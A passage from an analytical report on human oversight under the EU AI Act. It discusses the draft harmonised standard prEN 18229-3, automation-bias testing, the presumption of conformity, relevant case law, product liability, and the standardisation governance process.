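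The provider can work this out before the sale if it knows roughly how many alerts the system produces and how many patients one nurse will cover. It could then state a maximum in the instructions for use. The recruiter who had to review 300 applications in a day was also overloaded, but she could keep up by reading less, and the log would show no backlog. A standard that measures overload only by waiting times would therefore not detect her overload.

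### Three kinds of oversight measure

The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Article 14(3) requires measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, so the important question is when each type is enough.

In retrospective review, a person checks outputs after the system has produced them. This suits reversible harm. An employer that checks a sample of rejections every Friday can still invite a wrongly rejected applicant if the post is open. A Friday review would not help the surgeon's patient, though it might help later patients.

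Alert-triggered intervention requires somebody to act when the system signals a problem. This takes less attention, but the provider has to know in advance which problems to look for. The recruitment program could alert a recruiter to an unreadable part of a CV, but not to a bias that its developers never noticed.

Continuous monitoring does not depend on such a list of problems, because a person watches the system throughout. But it is also the category most affected by human limits, since people find it hard to stay attentive to a system that is nearly always right. A provider that relies on monitoring may therefore have to show that overseers can stay attentive for a full shift. Continuous monitoring can be less effective than a weekly review of well-chosen cases, even though it involves more supervision.

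A provider can presumably combine the categories. The surgical robot, for example, might need both an alert and a review of recordings after each operation. The headings don't show whether the draft ranks the categories by risk or lets providers choose freely and explain their choice. A ranking would be easier to enforce, but it could push providers of the riskiest systems towards continuous monitoring, where tired overseers are a particular problem.

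### Limits on what the provider can leave to its customers

Article 14(3) lets the provider specify measures for the deployer to carry out. A provider could abuse this by selling a poor system with a manual that tells customers to check everything. Clause 5.4 sets conditions for such measures, and one of its headings is "Limitations on residual risk".

The heading suggests some limit on how much risk the provider may leave to the customer. In the earlier example, the recruitment program ranks 40 of every 1,000 applicants too low, and the provider considers ten acceptable. A limit would require the provider to reduce the 40 first, whereas without one it could leave the other 30 to the recruiters and spend nothing on improving the model. Article 9 already favours this approach, because it puts safe design before other measures.

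The limit is unlikely to be a fixed number for all systems. The risk management draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but "does not specify acceptable risk levels". If the two drafts are meant to be used together, the provider would probably compare the risk it leaves to customers with its own criteria. An assessor could object to criteria that are vague or far too generous, but would have no official figure to compare them with.

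The two drafts are not yet fully consistent. The risk management draft, which entered enquiry in May 2026, still refers to the old single document on logging, transparency and human oversight. The committee can easily correct the reference, but it also needs to make sure that the content it refers to has not changed.

### Checklists or trials with people

The draft has a separate heading for testing for automation bias, which goes beyond the requirement in Article 14(4)(b) that overseers be enabled to remain "aware" of it. VDE's February outline of the single draft listed five topics, not including automation bias, but it was only a summary, so the clause may already have been in the draft.

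The clause is probably too short to contain a full experimental protocol, since in DIN's edition awareness of automation bias, testing for it and the start of the next clause all appear on page 21. The draft may leave the method to the provider, who could then choose anything from a questionnaire to a trial with planted errors.

Langer, Lazar and Baum set out this choice between checklists and trials. One of their sample checklist items is whether somebody has told the overseer about people's tendency to trust AI too much. An auditor can quickly check this in a training record, even if the overseer has since forgotten the training.

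A second problem with checklists is that adding detail makes them longer and less widely applicable. Langer and colleagues point out that their sample items only restate Article 14, and that a more substantive checklist could grow without end. It might include the skills an overseer needs or the longest time anyone should spend on the task. Each added item would be useful for some systems and irrelevant to others. For example, overseers of autonomous vehicles have to stay alert for long periods, while those in hiring may need training in ethical reasoning.

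The cost of a trial is easier to estimate. If the provider asks 30 recruiters to review 100 applications each, at five minutes per application, the reviews take 250 hours. At €50 an hour, that costs €12,500, before the provider pays anyone to design the study and analyse the results. A large software company could easily afford this, but a firm with four employees would find it a significant expense, especially if it had to repeat the trial after every update. Langer and colleagues also ask whether a change of personnel should trigger a new test. A provider with hundreds of customers could not run a new trial every time one of them changed staff.

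A single trial may not be enough either. The paper notes that reliable conclusions, such as which kind of explanation helps overseers most, often need several studies, and suggests that requirements may have to draw on meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments. Providers could share the cost of this research, since much of what they need to know about warnings and explanations applies to more than one product. But a meta-analysis can't show how well recruiters catch the errors of a particular program, because that is specific to the program.

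Vague standards also create uncertainty about compliance. The paper warns that this uncertainty weighs most on small businesses without a compliance department and could put them off using AI. A small provider might therefore prefer a demanding test with a clear pass mark to an easy checklist that an authority may later reject.

The two methods suit different parts of the draft. An assessor can check by inspection whether the override works and whether the instructions are complete, but somebody has to observe overseers to find out whether they react in time and notice errors. A sensible standard would probably require inspection for every system, require trials for those where a missed error does serious harm, and accept published research for the rest. This goes a little further than Langer and colleagues, who suggest an empirical study where a checklist gives no clear result. But a checklist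 can also give a clear result that is wrong, as it did for the surgeon's alert.

A test for automation bias alone would also miss the opposite error, which is rejecting correct outputs. No heading in the draft mentions this error.

### Should the standard refer to the state of research?

Laux and Ruschemeier propose a different solution to the problem of fixed checklists. They want the harmonised standards to refer to the "state of research" on automation bias, and ideally on human-AI interaction as a whole. Providers would then have to keep up with the findings and adjust their measures, and Laux and Ruschemeier think deployers should too. Such clauses are common in technology regulation. Laux and Ruschemeier would have accepted one in Article 14 itself, but they thought the legislature was unlikely to amend the article soon, whereas the standards were still open to change.

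The radiology experiment described earlier shows why a state-of-research clause could be useful. A standard written in 2024 might well have recommended that systems show a list of possible answers, the format that misled the radiologists most. The clause would have required providers to reconsider that format in light of the experiment, whereas a fixed checklist would have required them to keep it.

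The wider wording would also help with the gap in testing. Research on human-AI interaction covers overseers who distrust accurate systems as well as those who trust poor ones, so a provider could not satisfy the clause by addressing automation bias alone.

But the research is too unsettled to give a provider clear instructions. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to respond by examining the researchers' credentials closely and giving more weight to public or independent institutions. This is not very reassuring for a small provider, which has to choose a design now and may learn only years later whose studies a court trusts.

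A benchmark that changes with new research also conflicts with the purpose of a harmonised standard, which is to let a provider know before the sale that its product complies. If a new experiment is published the week after launch, it is unclear whether the product has become defective. The clause would need a time limit, such as a duty to review the research once a year and record the reasons for any decision not to act on it. An assessor can check whether the provider has done this without settling the scientific dispute.

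Laux and Ruschemeier recognise these practical limits. They call empirical testing of each oversight arrangement a possible "gold standard", but expect the legislature and the standards bodies to be reluctant to impose its cost on every high-risk system. They suggest instead a checklist of causes and remedies, based on current research and verified by psychologists. The heading on testing for automation bias suggests that the drafters were more open to testing than Laux and Ruschemeier expected, though a recommendation to test would fall well short of the gold standard.

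None of the headings refers to the state of research. The introduction to the risk management draft comes closer, describing a provider who takes into account "the generally acknowledged state of the art" when judging whether a system is fit for the market. That is a lower standard than the one Laux and Ruschemeier have in mind, because a finding usually becomes generally acknowledged only some years after researchers publish it.

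### The international guidance standard, ISO/IEC 42105

ISO and IEC, the international counterparts of CEN and CENELEC, are preparing a second document on human oversight, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (ISO/IEC 42105, 2024). It gives guidance on how people control and monitor AI systems, and builds on ISO/IEC TS 8200, an earlier technical specification on the controllability of automated AI systems.

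The two documents differ in what they are for and whom they address:

| | prEN 18229-3 | ISO/IEC 42105 |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Requirements and guidance | Guidance |
| Main readers | Organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service | All types of organisation |
| Origin | The Commission's request in support of the AI Act | An international project |
| Latest known stage | Public enquiry, in Germany until 7 October 2026 | Ballot on the draft until 19 February 2026, still in development in July |

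ISO/IEC 42105 is guidance, so a provider cannot fail to conform to it in the way it can fail to meet a requirement. It therefore gives an assessor a weak basis for rejecting a product. Its advantage is that it is written for all organisations, including deployers, who control much of what makes oversight work, such as the overseer's workload and freedom to override the system. The European draft can deal with these only through what the provider tells its customers, whereas ISO/IEC 42105 can address employers directly.

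The international project began earlier, in August 2023, but has not moved much faster. The committee draft went to a ballot in December 2024, and the next version, dated November 2025, was open for comment in Germany until 16 February 2026. The Luxembourg data sheet still listed the standard as under development in July, and ISO and IEC do not appear to have published it since.

Providers can use national guides before either document is finished. Spain's supervisory authority for AI, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to human oversight, which it plans to update as the European standards develop. The guide cites prEN 18229-1 as the relevant technical standard, but since the split, that number has belonged to the part on logging.

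## How a standard changes the force of the legal duty

Providers do not have to follow a European standard on human oversight. A company that sells a CV-ranking program, for example, may show in its own way that recruiters can oversee the program. But once the EU has cited a standard in its Official Journal, following it brings a legal advantage, which can determine who has to prove what when an authority doubts that oversight works.

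### From request to citation

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft quality management standard, defines the essential requirements behind a standard by "the results to be attained", without specifying technical solutions. EU product law has worked this way since 1985. Defining requirements by their results fits the view that Article 14(1) imposes a strict duty to deliver a system that people can effectively oversee.

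A standard acquires its legal effect in stages:

1. *Request.* The Commission asks the standards bodies for a standard and specifies which legal requirements it should cover. CEN and CENELEC accepted the 2023 request on AI, and the Commission replaced it in 2025 with a version based on the final Act.
2. *Drafting.* Experts appointed by national standards bodies write the text. Seven Commission officials follow the AI committee as observers, without a vote.
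3. *Voting.* The national bodies vote on the draft in the public enquiry and normally again on the final text.
4. *Assessment.* The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and with its own request. It can hire outside consultants for this, but has chosen to use its own staff for AI.
5. *Citation.* If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal.

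The criteria for the fourth stage could limit what the human oversight standard can require. The European Commission described them in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. Tests should be reproducible, and requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. The standard should also avoid interpreting the law.

Trials with people do not easily meet the first criterion. Suppose recruiters catch 80% of planted errors on average, and a provider tests 30 recruiters with ten planted errors each. Even if all 300 attempts were independent, about one trial in 20 would give a result below 75.5% or above 84.5%. With a pass mark of 80%, the same program would pass only about half of its trials. A standard can address this by requiring more participants or by setting a lower pass mark with a stated margin of error. But the criterion still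 gives drafters a reason to prefer inspecting a stop button, which works the same way every time.

### What the provider gains

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, the presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the cited standard covers, which are listed in the standard's Annex ZA. In the quality management draft, one row of the annex is marked "Not covered", and another makes the presumption conditional on a risk management system that complies with Article 9. If the annex to the human oversight standard omitted automation bias, a provider that followed the whole standard would still need other evidence that it met the requirement on automation bias. The presumption also ends if the standard's reference is removed from the Official Journal.

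Providers of biometric systems can also avoid an outside assessment by applying the standards. Article 43 allows the maker of a stadium's face recognition system to assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards that cover the Act's requirements. Otherwise, a notified body must assess the system. Providers of other Annex III systems, such as recruitment software, assess their own products whether or not they apply the standards.

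A provider that doesn't use the standard must describe its own solutions in the technical documentation and be ready to defend them. This could be expensive for a small company, so the standard may be hard to avoid even though it is voluntary.

### When an authority doubts that oversight works

Suppose a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products on sale, suspects that recruiters cannot oversee the recruitment program. If the provider did not use a cited standard, the authority can ask it to prove that recruiters can oversee the program. If the provider did use one, the presumption "shifts the regulatory burden of proof" to the authority, according to a European Commission Q&A.

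This could determine who pays for a trial. The trial in the earlier example, with 30 recruiters, cost €12,500 in reviewers' time alone. If the standard requires such a trial, the provider has to run it to gain the presumption. If a training manual and a working override are enough to meet the standard, the authority may have to run the trial itself, and it has many other products to check.

The authority can rebut the presumption by finding that the provider did not follow the standard, for example because the override fails to record the recruiter's decision, or that the standard does not cover the issue in doubt. The presumption is harder to rebut for a program that meets every clause but that recruiters still cannot oversee. Article 79 of the Act allows for such cases, because it requires an authority that restricts a non-compliant system to state whether the cause is a shortcoming in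 a harmonised standard. This requirement would make little sense if following the standard always proved compliance. Under Article 82, an authority can even demand measures against a system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

A member state or the European Parliament can also object to the standard itself. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. A withdrawal would affect every provider that relied on the standard, so a single bad trial is unlikely to lead to one.

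If a provider follows the standard and its system still fails, the provider would have to correct the system but would have a good argument against a heavy fine. Article 99 requires authorities to consider whether an infringement was intentional or negligent, and it is hard to call a provider negligent for trusting a standard that the Commission approved.

### Common specifications as a fallback

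Article 41 allows the Commission to write technical rules, called common specifications. It may do so only if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something inadequate, for instance in how it addresses fundamental rights. There must also be no cited standard for the requirement, and none expected within a reasonable time.

Common specifications give providers the same presumption, but make it harder to choose another method, because the provider must then justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If a specification required recruiters to catch 80% of planted errors, a provider that relied on a checklist would have to explain why the checklist was at least as good.

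In its February reply, the European Commission said it had no plans for common specifications. It might issue guidance to cover delays and would reconsider if the finished standards failed its assessment. Guidance would help providers understand Article 14 but would not shift the burden of proof.

### *James Elliott*: a standard as part of EU law

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin with crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which made it swell, and cracks appeared in the building. The contract required stone that met an Irish standard based on a harmonised European one. The Irish Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether that court could interpret the European standard.

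In *James Elliott* (C-613/14), the EU Court of Justice held in 2016 that it could interpret a harmonised standard because the standard was part of EU law. A private organisation had written it, but the Commission had initiated and monitored the work, and publication in the Official Journal gave the standard legal effects.

The same reasoning should apply to a cited standard on human oversight. If a German court and a Spanish court disagreed about what the standard's clause on reaction time requires, either could ask the Court of Justice to interpret it, and the Court's reading would prevail over the drafters'. The Court would probably read the clause in the light of Article 14, since a standard implements the Act and cannot amend it.

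In the second part of the judgment, the Court limited the presumption, holding that it does not determine whether a product is fit for its purpose under national contract law. An employer that finds its recruitment program impossible to oversee could therefore sue the provider for breach of contract, even if the provider had followed the standard. Following the standard would be useful evidence for the provider, but not a complete defence.

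### *Public.Resource.Org*: access to the text

Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused, partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), the Court of Justice annulled the refusal in March 2024. It held that the standards were part of EU law, that people must be able to find out what the law is, and that the public interest in disclosure therefore prevailed.

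Once the Official Journal cites the human oversight standard, a rejected job applicant should be able to get a free copy from the Commission. She could then check whether the standard required the provider to test for automation bias. She would still need the provider's documents to find out whether it had done the testing.

The judgment is less useful to people who want to influence a draft. The European Commission argues that a draft has no legal effect and so is not yet part of EU law, and that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies commercially. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), a letter to the Commission's president, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had not decided whether the public interest might also require the disclosure of minutes and lists of participants.

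### What remains open for deployers

The presumption in Article 40 concerns the requirements for high-risk systems, so an employer cannot use it to show that its recruiters have the training, authority and support that Article 26 requires. An employer that gives a recruiter 96 seconds per application cannot defend that limit by citing the provider's compliance with the standard.

The standard can still affect the employer through the instructions for use, which the employer must take measures to follow. If the standard required providers to state the minimum review time as a condition of use, the employer could hardly argue that the five minutes only described the provider's trial.

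A standard giving deployers their own presumption of conformity seems unlikely soon. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, its current request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, but not Article 26. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu does provide for standards that help companies comply jointly with other product laws and with Sections 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Section 3 includes Article 26. But a standard on how many recruiters an employer needs would conflict with the criterion against requirements on a company's resources.

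### Who pays when an overseen system causes harm

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, including software. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

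In the earlier example, a robot mistakes an artery for other tissue. Its maker followed a cited standard that required three in four surgeons to react to the alert in time. The patient's surgeon did not react in time, and the patient was injured. The maker can argue that the robot met the recognised safety requirements, and a court must take relevant requirements into account. But the patient can reply that nobody expects a safety alert to fail with one surgeon in four.

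The directive exempts a manufacturer if the defect results from complying with legal requirements. That exemption hardly applies to a voluntary standard, because the manufacturer was free to build something safer. *James Elliott* also suggests that the presumption of conformity does not decide private claims, although that case concerned a contract and an older directive.

Breaking the AI Act would put the maker in a much worse position. A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. Article 14 looks like such a requirement where the risk is physical injury. A patient who could show that surgeons were unable to oversee the robot effectively would not have to prove the defect separately.

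The directive keeps a manufacturer fully liable to an injured person even when someone else's mistake contributed to the damage. The manufacturer of a defective robot would therefore owe the patient the same amount despite the surgeon's slow reaction, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. This makes it harder to use the overseer as a "liability sponge". If the robot was not defective, the patient has to rely on national rules about the hospital's or the surgeon's fault.

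None of this would help the rejected job applicant much, because the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not a lost interview or discrimination by itself. She would need a claim under another law, such as one against discrimination. The Commission had proposed a separate AI liability directive but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Should private bodies set the pass mark?

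Deciding how many missed errors are acceptable is partly a value judgement. If a standard lets recruiters miss two errors in ten, the organisation that wrote it has decided how many wrongly rejected applicants the EU will tolerate, and critics object that private organisations should not make such decisions. The Commission's criteria don't really solve this problem. They require a standard to avoid interpreting the law, and setting a threshold for "effectively" would be an interpretation. If the standard sets no threshold, the provider makes the value judgement instead.

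The European Commission replies that it controls the process by defining the task before drafting, attending meetings during it, and assessing afterwards whether the standard protects people adequately. It admits, however, that it may not interfere with the technical content as long as the standard respects EU law. If it considered a pass mark too low for the Act, it could refuse to cite the standard, but it could set a higher one itself only through common specifications.

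#### Industry influence

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the AI committee. The Commission replied by citing a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against the complaint, but the results are on a platform that outsiders cannot access, and the Commission has no official statistics. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, since a company can pay an expert to attend every meeting.

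The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems, and therefore much of the necessary expertise. This is a reasonable argument against banning these experts, but a less convincing one against publishing who employs them.

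The Commission also funds organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. For example, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), which leads the AI committee's group on inclusiveness, receives an average of €366,000 a year for its standardisation work on all products. But the Commission acknowledges that such organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

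#### The Ombudsman's decision

The Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. To improve transparency, the Ombudsman suggested that the Commission encourage the standards bodies to open up their procedures.

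The standards bodies keep working documents confidential, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who said what. In a note attached to the Commission's reply, CEN and CENELEC pointed to the public enquiry and to unusual efforts to inform people about the AI standards, including a website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. Outsiders can use these to follow the work, but not to find out which company argued for a weaker test of oversight.

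#### Skipping the final vote

Under the ordinary rules in CENELEC's *HAS assessment process (Innovative process)*, a committee may skip the final vote on a harmonised standard only if the enquiry is positive, any problems from the assessment can be solved, the committee makes no technical changes, and a simple majority of the committee agrees to skip the vote.

The standards bodies decided in October 2025 that the delayed AI standards would be expected to skip the vote after a positive enquiry. CEN-CENELEC explain that the committee will then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, which it will start work on as soon as the current one is published.

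Suppose several countries approve the draft standard but comment that its test for automation bias does not cover human overseers who reject correct outputs. The committee could publish the standard without fixing this. If the Commission then cited it, providers who followed the standard would be presumed to comply with the legal duty despite a known gap, perhaps for years.

CEN and CENELEC describe the measure as exceptional and temporary, and say they consulted the organisations that represent societal interests. Their strongest argument is that the national bodies still vote in the enquiry and can reject a bad draft, as they did with the first quality management draft. A late standard would also hurt providers, who would have to comply with Article 14 without knowing what evidence authorities will accept. But the shortcut makes the Commission's assessment more important, because there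 is no later vote in which to reject a draft whose problems were missed in the enquiry.

### The forklift that fails to brake

Even a good standard depends on the law behind it for its legal force. The Omnibus removed machinery from the part of the AI Act that directly applies the high-risk requirements. The Commission has until August 2028 to add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and until then manufacturers may rely on the standards written for the AI Act.

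Writing for the ETUC, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* that standards "cannot create a protection that the legislation itself does not guarantee". They describe a forklift whose AI is supposed to trigger the emergency brake. When a colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the AI fails to recognise them and the driver has to brake instead, and nothing explains the failure or records its cause.

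The legal point is sound. A presumption of conformity helps a manufacturer show that it has met a legal requirement. If machinery law contains no equivalent to Article 14, a manufacturer can still follow the oversight standard, but an authority cannot use Article 14 against a competitor that ignores the standard. The authority would have to rely on more general machine safety rules.

The practical gap may be smaller than Ståhl and Romani suggest, at least for now. The AI Act's requirements for products under Annex I would not have applied until 2 August 2028 anyway, so workers lose little unless the Commission transfers the requirements late or weakens them, which is the outcome they fear most.

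### A guide without a presumption

The human oversight guide from Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), offers practical help but no legal advantage. A provider that follows it still has to prove that its system meets Article 14. AESIA would find it awkward to condemn a measure it had recommended, but an authority in another country could disregard the guide.

The guide is quite demanding on automation bias. It suggests a "forced error" mode in which the system deliberately produces wrong outputs to test the people who will oversee it. For instance, insulin pump software proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the error, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The provider builds this mode, and the deployer uses it for training and for tests before launch.

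The mode is meant only for test environments, because a planted error in real use could hurt a patient. This is sensible, but doctors who know they are in a test are likely to be more alert than usual, so the results would tend to overstate how well they oversee the pump.

The guide also sometimes goes beyond Article 14. It usually recommends that a person validate each action of a high-risk system, even when there are many, and advises against relying on later review. Article 14 allows more choice because it requires measures that fit the risk and the context. If a harmonised standard made validating every action the only route to the presumption of conformity, providers would have a strong reason to do it. Because the guide is advisory, they can still show that reviewing a well-chosen sample works better than having a tired official approve every case.

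The guide doesn't have to satisfy the Commission's criteria for standards, so it can address deployers directly. It recommends that they set up oversight procedures, train their staff and evaluate what they have learned. An employer that followed this advice would have useful evidence under Article 26, where it cannot rely on any presumption.
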